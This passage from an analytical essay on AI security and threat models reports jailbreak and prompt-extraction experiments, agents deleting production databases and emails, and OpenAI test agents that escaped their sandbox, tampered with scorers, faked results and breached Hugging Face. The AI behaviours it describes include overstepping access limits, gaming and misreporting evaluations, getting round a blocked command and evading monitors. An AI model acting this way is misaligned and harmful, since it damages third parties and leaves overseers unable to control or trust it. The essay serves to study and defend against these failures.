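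The successful defence was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. It let nothing through, either alone or combined with all the other defences, in what the paper reports as 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so one of these figures must be wrong. Deep and colleagues conclude that security has to come from such code and not from the model under attack.

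That advice is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The filter blocked replies that contained the secret text, and the scoring program counted a leak only if a reply contained that text. The filter would therefore block almost any reply that would have counted as a leak, so a perfect score was close to inevitable however many messages the attacker sent. If Gemini had spelled out a password with a space between the letters, the reply would have passed the filter and the scoring program would have missed the leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded or reworded secrets.

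The task was also unusually easy to police, because a developer knows his passwords and can write a program to look for them. Nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a nerve agent, so Anthropic has to train a filter to recognise dangerous chemistry, and the filter makes errors. A developer can also avoid the password problem altogether by keeping passwords out of the model's instructions, which the paper also recommends.

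The paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is slightly too strong. With all the defences in place except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, but none extracted a secret. Several imperfect defences may have worked better together than any one of them alone, but this was a single run, and a longer one might have ended differently.

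The researchers also tried three models without any added defence. GPT-5.4 and Gemini leaked everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one reply. The researchers take this as evidence that Claude is more resistant. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may instead have been a worse or less willing attacker.

### What a fixed list of attacks can measure

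Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks treats them as a hazard, like the wall in a crash test. It measures how often the defence fails against attacks that weren't designed with it in mind. This is useful because many people copy jailbreaks from internet forums and give up if they don't work. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop such opportunists.

Suppose a defence stops 98 of the 100 attacks on a list. Its failure rate is 2%, but an attacker who finds the two methods that work will stop using the other 98. If both keep working, his success rate will soon be close to 100%, even though the defence has not changed. Only a test in which the attacker can respond to his failures will detect this.

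Adaptive tests can also mislead if they are short. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, repeating the security rules appeared to be an excellent defence after 25 rounds, when only one attack in 250 had extracted a harmless fragment. By round 277 the attacker had nearly everything. The leaks jumped from almost nothing to a near-total loss in a single round, so the early results gave little warning. Anthropic's five quiet days in February 2025 are a similar case.

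The scoring needs to be checked as carefully as the defence. The best attempts on Anthropic's prototype mostly reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or produced answers so long that they gained marks through length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mainly exploited the grading. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers likewise learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. In these cases the scoring made attacks look more successful than they were, while in the test of the output filter it could hide successes. Someone has to read a sample of the results, as Nasr and colleagues did with their successful attacks.

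According to Nasr and colleagues, the best outcome of a test is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A useful report of that result would include how many people tried to break the defence, for how long, what they knew about it and what they stood to win. A claim that nobody broke a defence in 1,700 hours is more meaningful than a claim that it blocks 99% of attacks.

### How long experts need

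The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by timing skilled attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But in some cases the time required had risen sharply. The time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart.

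*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the times as about ten minutes and seven hours. Progress was uneven. For one model, attackers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than models companies keep on their own servers.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to the effort and money that companies spend on safeguards. If he is right, companies can protect areas other than biology, but they will have to spend effort and money on each one, because better models won't automatically come with better safeguards.

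These timings come from 2025, before AISI's researchers published their automated attack. Now that programs can do some of the work, the price of a jailbreak may be a better measure than the time it takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for the weakest model tested. The testers found none for the two strongest models, and estimate that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. They call these figures "optimistic numbers" because the estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort.

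### Whether rising effort counts as success

Requiring that nobody can jailbreak a model seems too strict a standard for success, and every developer has failed it so far. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with good tools. A safe that would eventually open is still useful, because an alarm may go off and the police may arrive during the delay.

Seven hours of attempts on a model gives a company time to notice the attack and close the account, but ten minutes probably doesn't. The delay helps much less if nobody is watching, or if the attacker can spread his attempts over many accounts. It doesn't help at all with models that people can download, because they can attack their own copies for as long as they like.

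Higher costs also put off attackers who have little to gain. Someone who wants to annoy his neighbours won't spend $14,000 to do it, but a fraud ring that makes millions might, and so might a government. The hackers that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state could presumably have assigned an expert to the work for a day.

The timings are hard to interpret because many people can use a jailbreak that one person found. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and a thousand people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. The number of hours therefore matters less than how quickly the company finds out and fixes the flaw. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and works for a day is a much smaller problem than one that takes a week to find and works for a year. AISI's published timings cover only the time needed to find a jailbreak.

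Attackers can also switch to another model. The hackers in Mexico used OpenAI's models alongside Claude, and anyone who can't afford to break the strongest model can try the one that costs $58 to break. If the weaker model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, the stronger model's safeguards protect only its developer's reputation. Safeguards do more good when only the best-protected models have the dangerous ability. That may be true of some advanced help with biology, but less protected models can clearly write phishing emails.

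## Deleted databases and other failures without an attacker

AI agents have deleted databases and emails, and helped expose private data, without anyone attacking them. In four cases from early 2026, the access limits that security engineers recommend would probably have prevented most of the damage. Ordinary precautions such as separate backups and delayed deletion would have prevented much of it too. Imagining an attacker is little help with many other AI failures, including invented legal citations.

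### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, as its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them. Crane describes what happened as follows:

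1. The agent came across a mismatch in some login credentials.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an API token, which is a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a delete command, which Railway's system carried out immediately without asking for confirmation.
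5. The volume contained the production database, the one that customers relied on, along with its backups.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. He writes that Railway gave its customers no way to limit what a token could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. In both versions, a token meant for managing domains had access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account.

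The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By 27 April it had, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

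When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had broken its rules and had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write something plausible whether or not it describes the cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot. The main rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but deleting a volume is not a git command. Railway does confirm the token, the command and the deletion.

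Abdelwahab says the deletion happened because an agent works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift from what the user wanted. He also accepts that Railway's design contributed. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the command the agent sent took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to such commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

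### Three other failures

Two months earlier, Claude Code had deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, blames himself in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Terraform, which builds and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a record called a state file. He had left the file on his old laptop, so Terraform began duplicating everything.

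Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates, then copied the old state file to his new laptop. He did not notice that Claude had replaced the new state file with the old one. Claude then suggested a single command that would delete everything listed in the state file, and Grigorev let it run. It destroyed the platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

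In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had switched off the permission prompts. Claude had also advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

In the third case, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was too large for the model to take in at once, so OpenClaw compressed the earlier text to make room. Yue says her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting hundreds of emails.

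Yue sent messages such as "do not do that" from her phone, but the agent continued until she ran to her computer and shut it down. Someone on X replied that the single word "stop" would have worked. PC Gamer (2026) reports that she had tried variations on it but not the word by itself. The only evidence available to outsiders is Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer acknowledges that the story may not be true.

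The fourth case happened inside Meta in March. The Information reports that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without approval. An employee followed the agent's incorrect advice, and for over two hours engineers had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled".

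### What would have prevented them

The table lists measures that would probably have prevented each failure or reduced the damage. The numbers are those of the AIID's entries.

| Incident | Measures from security | Measures from reliability engineering |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (1469) | A token that could change only domains | Delayed deletion, and backups stored elsewhere |
| DataTalks.Club (1424) | Separate credentials that could not reach the course platform | Deletion protection, independent backups, and a person reading the plan before it runs |
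| OpenClaw email (1542) | Permission to read emails but not delete them | A confirmation step in ordinary code, a dependable stop button, and a trial on a large inbox |
| Meta advice (1471) | A second person's approval before anyone widens access to data | Trying the change on a test system first |

Security and reliability engineers both use many of these measures. Security engineers separate staging from production so that an attacker who breaks into one can't reach the other, and reliability engineers do it so that a botched test doesn't affect customers. Confirmation steps and second approvals guard against both fraud and carelessness.

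Who made a mistake can also matter less than it seems. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over recent outages at Amazon. Internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but Amazon blamed one outage on a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Limiting how far one change can spread would help whether an engineer or an agent made the change.

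The backups in the first two cases failed for a reason that Yudkowsky's example of the password file illustrates. The chance of losing data permanently is

P(permanent loss) = P(deletion) × P(backup also lost, given deletion)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an accidental deletion in a year is 1%. If the backup is stored elsewhere and fails 5% of the time, the chance of permanent loss is 0.05%. If deleting the database also deletes the backup, the chance is 1%, the same as with no backup. Grigorev and Crane both assumed that their backups were independent, and neither had tested the assumption. The security mindset's distrust of untested assumptions would have helped them, though they didn't need its attention to opponents. A good reliability engineer would have given the same advice. Grigorev now restores a backup every night to check that it works.

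Clearer instructions would probably have helped least. Yue's instruction was clear, and she had already deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved her rule to memory, but a saved rule is still text that the model may not follow. Crane rightly concludes that the limits have to be in the systems an agent uses rather than in "a paragraph of text the model is supposed to read and obey."

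### Why agents are unlike most hazards

When the PocketOS agent needed a token, it searched the files for one, as an intruder would and a flood could not. It was trying to finish its task and, as far as anyone knows, had no other aim, but its search made a forgotten token dangerous.

Grigorev gives a similar example he saw on Twitter. A programmer had blocked a command that deletes files. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tried the command and found it blocked, it wrote a short program that deleted the files. The story is second-hand but plausible, because developers train these agents to get around obstacles. Blocking one command stops a programmer from deleting files by accident, but it may not stop an agent that keeps looking for a way to complete its task.

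Grigorev concludes that anyone running a serious system should isolate it so thoroughly that an agent whose "life goal becomes destroying production" could reach only the test environment. He recommends planning for a hostile agent even though he doesn't think Claude was hostile, or even to blame. His advice is the best support these cases give the argument from human attackers. An agent can defeat weak safeguards much as an attacker does, so a design that would stop an attacker is often good for an honest agent too.

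But Grigorev did not take all of his own advice. He set up the new project separately in Terraform and exported backups to independent storage, but kept a single Amazon account because two would be too much work for one person. This is probably sensible for a course platform, where a day's outage is a nuisance, but a hospital or a bank would need more separation.

### Failures that an imagined attacker doesn't explain

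On a hazard-based view, most AI failures are accidents, and developers should study them as investigators study plane crashes. Considerable evidence supports this view. In Atherton's spring and summer roundups, 74 of the 257 entries are in the groups for unreliable documents, chatbot harms and physical machines, and only a few of those 74 involve someone who meant harm.

Some lawyers have filed briefs that cite cases a language model invented, and an Indian company-law tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in a decision. A language model produces text that resembles a real citation, and a busy lawyer doesn't look it up. Nobody planned these errors, so asking who might want the court to read a false citation doesn't explain them. The remedy is to check every citation against a database of real cases.

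Robotaxis also fail without an attacker. One of Waymo's reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the flood swept it into a waterway. To prevent this, engineers need to know how often roads flood, what deep water looks like in the car's sensor data and when the car should turn back. They learn these things from weather records and test drives, and imagining a saboteur would add little.

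Harmful conversations with chatbots are even harder to describe as a contest between attacker and defender. Atherton lists a user who spent more than 20 hours a week with a ChatGPT "boyfriend" and grieved when its context reset. Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced another user's delusions before his suicide. These users weren't trying to defeat a safeguard. Preventing such harm requires knowing how vulnerable people behave over weeks of conversation, which a security engineer has no particular reason to know.

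Time spent on attackers is also time not spent on other failures. A company whose ten engineers work only on jailbreaks has nobody left to study long conversations, and it may be neglecting the greater danger.

### How far designing for the worst input helps

The natural reply is that a system which is safe on the worst possible input is also safe on every accidental one. In symbols, if *L* is the loss from an input, then

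average *L* ≤ worst-case *L*

Suppose an agent's credentials reach only a test database that costs $500 to rebuild. Whether a thief steals the credentials or the agent misreads an instruction, they can't be used to destroy more than $500 worth of data, and nobody has to predict which will happen. This reply is correct, and it covers the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases well.

Limiting a system's permissions works less well when the harm comes from something the system has to be able to do. A robotaxi has to be able to drive, and the worst thing it can do while driving is kill someone. No limit on its permissions removes that possibility, so its makers have to make crashes rare, which means studying ordinary roads. A legal assistant has to be able to write citations, and it needs no extra access to write a false one.

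The Meta case has the same difficulty. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" because it only needed a person to trust it. Barring the agent from posting would have helped a little, but the engineer might have passed on the bad advice himself. Requiring a second approval for some of the changes the employee could make would have helped more.

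Developers never test every input. They test the ones they think of, and people looking for attacks may not think of a large inbox. A red team could have spent weeks planting malicious instructions in Yue's emails without discovering that the volume of email alone made the agent lose her instructions. An attacker who knew about the flaw could presumably exploit it by flooding an inbox, but a routine trial with more emails would have been an easier way to find it.

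Measures against attackers can conflict with measures against accidents. Grigorev's nightly copies protect his students' work from deletion, but each copy gives a thief another place to steal it from. Someone worried only about theft would keep as few copies as possible. A robotaxi that stopped whenever its sensor readings looked suspicious would be harder to trick into a crash, but it would also stop more often in front of ambulances.

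## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, mostly to learn how to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff had given them a hacking task, switched off some of their safeguards and missed several warnings, so people disagree about how much the agents' own aims were to blame.

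### The test and the early warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack. Each agent gets a target program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do.

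Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw didn't allow the attack the task required. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack in the intended way.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

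OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But in May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal service when they couldn't find files they needed, and some got onto the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal service, and OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, blocked the method the agents had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

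### From a message board to Hugging Face

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

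OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one of them decided that its task was impossible and set up a message board to ask other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents found a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the target, in less than four hours according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They would have passed if they had submitted these flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail anyone who had got the flag by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to defeat it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

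One agent had the same task as the board's founder and much more computing time. It handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some of these agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records of their work. At least 96 of the transcripts contain faked results, though all the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join them. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours took part. By early on 12 July, the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. Many of them, including all the main coordinators,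 then stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, according to an account reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A human thief with the same access would probably have taken more.

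### How OpenAI found out, and what it changed

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July it disclosed an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but it did not know whose agents they were. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

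The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI that agents had attacked its own systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, so OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

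OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the internal model. It is also cutting its research systems' access to the internet and adding several independent barriers, so that one failure won't let an agent out. Other models now monitor agents' chains of thought during training and testing, and they alert staff at any hour to the most serious signs of trouble. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

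OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but staff received an alarm in June and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing runs probably matters more than the extra alarms.

### What METR concluded about the motive

Wijk and his colleagues can't observe a motive directly, so they looked at the reasons the agents wrote down. They had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

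| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels suggest that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts overlap, since most agents were interested in both, but the difference matters because tampering with the scorer, unlike stealing solutions, also attacks the means by which anyone would discover the cheating.

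The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised attacks only on the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But no agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

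These reasons are better evidence than the confession PocketOS's founder got from his agent, because the agents wrote them before they acted. The evidence is still imperfect, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more text than they could read, so AI agents analysed most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators say that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The table of motives depends on its judgement much more than the number of messages or the fact of the breach does.

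OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked the investigators to look only at the days around the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. He wanted the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. That seems a reasonable standard for investigating an attack on another company, and OpenAI's terms fell well short of it.

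### Similar cases

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Several other cases make this combination look less rare.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some of them as early as April. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said an incident involving the institute was separate from the Hugging Face attack. In October, agents run by Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI (AI Incident Database, number 1828).

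METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The July attack may well have been unusual in scale, but agents' tendency to break rules when they get stuck on a test doesn't seem confined to one model.

### Which threat model fits

The human-attacker model fits badly, since no person chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted anything from it. The attack also differed from an ordinary hazard such as a software bug, because the agents searched for passwords and recruited hundreds of helpers. The distinction hardly mattered to Hugging Face's defenders at the time, because they had to find the intruder and lock it out whoever had sent it, but it matters more for deciding what OpenAI should fix.

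#### Misaligned aims

In the post that accompanied its technical report, OpenAI says that the models took actions that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Wijk and his colleagues also treat the attack as a misalignment incident. The agents had a narrow, unintended aim, which was to get a passing score without doing the task as instructed. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and his colleagues claim that the agents wanted power or wished Hugging Face harm.

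OpenAI's training may have produced this aim. The company found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Over the training runs that led to the models in the attack, agents cheated more often and also more often probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access.

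Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. For example, they ended their runs early so that a hidden program could report how the scorer worked. An agent devoted only to its own task would not do that. The sacrifice was less dramatic than it sounds, because many of them believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag, and OpenAI had trained the internal model to cooperate, though it hadn't asked the agents to help one another cheat.

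There is little evidence of anything more sinister. The agents hid their actions mainly from automatic scorers and security checks, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to deceive people.

#### Excessive pursuit of an assigned goal

Others think the agents simply tried too hard to do what they had been told. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) takes the incident to show how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

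The impossible tasks support this view. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. This looks like how a diligent worker would behave if given an impossible task and no way to quit.

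But the agents knew that their assigned goal was to get the flag by using a particular flaw. They abandoned that goal and worked to make it look as though they had achieved it. Fortune suggested in July that the models might not have regarded this as cheating, but METR's later findings make that hard to believe. The agents pursued the score to excess, and OpenAI didn't intend the score to be their aim. Stated precisely, then, this view is close to a mild version of the claim that the agents were misaligned.

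#### Operator error

Schneier focuses on the company, asking why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under America's main law against hacking and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet after a student released it in 1988. One difference is that the student deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI intended to keep its agents contained. Willison (2026) calls the attack "accidental" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and Hugging Face's chief executive told The Record that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

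The case against OpenAI is strong. It restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service, and it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. These mistakes explain how the agents were able to attack, but OpenAI still needs to know why they did.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Operator error is compatible with either account of the agents' aims, so the main question is how much the error and the aims each contributed to the attack. Experiments could help answer it.

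| Finding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The model still tampers with scorers when every task is solvable | Misaligned aims |
| The model stops once it can report a task as impossible and get credit for doing so | Excessive pursuit of an assigned goal |
| Many companies' models attack in OpenAI's test setup, but hardly any do so in a better one | Operator error |

OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and software that customers get.

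That result is less reassuring for a company that runs many agents, since the message board in July started with a single agent. OpenAI doesn't give the original rate, but if it was 10%, a 100-fold reduction would bring it to 0.1%, and about 20 out of 20,000 agents would still attack.

The other two experiments would be hard to run on the model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred researchers from using it. This was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't ask the model anything. Researchers could still test GPT-5.6 Sol, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

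Training records would help too. If a model's attacks became more common only after training had rewarded similar cheating, that would suggest it had learned an aim. OpenAI's review provides some evidence of this. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Its own investigation of the July attack didn't cover the agents' training, or whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

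On present evidence, the misaligned-AI model fits the agents' behaviour best, if "misaligned" means only that they pursued a score in ways they knew OpenAI didn't want. This doesn't imply that they had a lasting ambition to escape or to harm anyone.

### Whether the argument still needs to set misalignment aside

Human attackers are reason enough for security engineering even if no AI system is ever misaligned, so people who disagreed about misalignment could still agree about security. Since July 2026, it has been less important to make the case for security without assuming misalignment.

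If the agents had misaligned aims, that is a direct reason to guard against them, without any comparison to human criminals. If they merely tried too hard, then an AI with no bad aims can break into another company, and the same precautions would help. Blaming the operators leads to a similar conclusion, because their main errors were to rely on barriers that hadn't faced a determined attack and to let a test continue after an alarm. OpenAI's own recommendations include least privilege, isolation and several independent controls, all familiar defences against human intruders.

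The incident isn't evidence that people attack AI systems, so it can't replace the cases of fraud, theft and prompt injection. It also involved agents that people had told to hack, with some safeguards switched off. A sceptic could reasonably say it shows that AI companies should isolate such tests much better, but shows nothing about simple chatbots, such as one that answers questions about train times.

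The incident matters more for the ambitious conclusion, which also depends on the disputed premise that training an advanced AI poses problems like those an attacker poses. OpenAI assumed that agents in separate test environments would not work together or leave those environments. The agents looked for ways around both restrictions and found them, and OpenAI's training had rewarded that kind of search. This is some of the best evidence so far for the premise, though it comes mainly from one company's models in one kind of test.

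## Whether attack-resistant design is justified if no AI is misaligned

Human attackers are reason enough to limit what AI agents can do and to put strong safeguards on the few models with dangerous abilities that other models lack. They are a weaker reason to make every chatbot hard to jailbreak, because a criminal can often get the same help from a model with fewer safeguards.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

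A safeguard is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs:

*A* × *s* × *L* > *R* + *C* + *E*

On the left, *A* is the number of attacks a year that would succeed without the safeguard, *s* is the share of those attacks it stops, and *L* is the average loss from a successful attack. The right side contains the yearly costs of wrongly refused requests (*R*), computing (*C*) and engineering (*E*).

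Suppose a company's chatbot receives a billion requests a year, and 2,000 of them come from criminals who would each use the answer to do $5,000 of damage. A filter that stops 80% of these attacks prevents $8 million of damage. If it also refuses 0.05% of honest requests, and each refusal wastes $2 of the user's time, the refusals cost about $1 million. Computing costs another $1 million and engineers cost $2 million, so the filter costs $4 million in total, half of what it saves. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate for its latest filters. The other figures are invented, and the incident databases are too incomplete to supply real values for *A* and *L*.

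A developer pays for the engineers and computing that safeguards require, but people outside the company suffer most of the damage from attacks. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on safeguards, which is an argument for legal liability or shared minimum standards.

The calculation changes if a stopped attacker can turn to an unprotected model. The damage prevented is then:

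*A* × *s* × *L* × (1 − *d* × *e*)

Here *d* is the share of stopped attackers who switch, and *e* is the damage they do with the second model as a fraction of what they would have done with the first. If 70% switch and do 80% as much damage, the filter prevents only 44% of the $8 million, or about $3.5 million, which no longer covers the cost.

The share who switch probably varies a lot. Mr. Deepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after press coverage and a new American law. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) cites research suggesting that the activity moved to other sites and didn't fall overall. Yet he also thinks that strict rules on mainstream platforms could significantly reduce the volume of such images. Both could be true, because people who seek out a specialist site are more determined than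 someone who asks a chatbot on impulse.

Attackers can often switch between companies' models cheaply. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a jailbreak that reliably got help with cyberattacks from xAI's Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $24 to find, and some successful attacks used pieces that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard of defences that some developers already use. If every company met it, fewer attackers could switch, so each company's safeguards would do more good.

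The attacker's ability to switch to an unprotected model matters much less in prompt injection. A thief who wants a particular person's emails gains nothing from a model of his own, because only the victim's assistant can open the mailbox. He could try an ordinary phishing email or choose another victim, but the protected user is still safer. Switching therefore weakens the case for training models to refuse requests much more than it weakens the case for limiting what agents can do.

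### Attackers who use open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and can retrain it to stop refusing. Rescorla reports that uncensored versions of popular open models are widely available.

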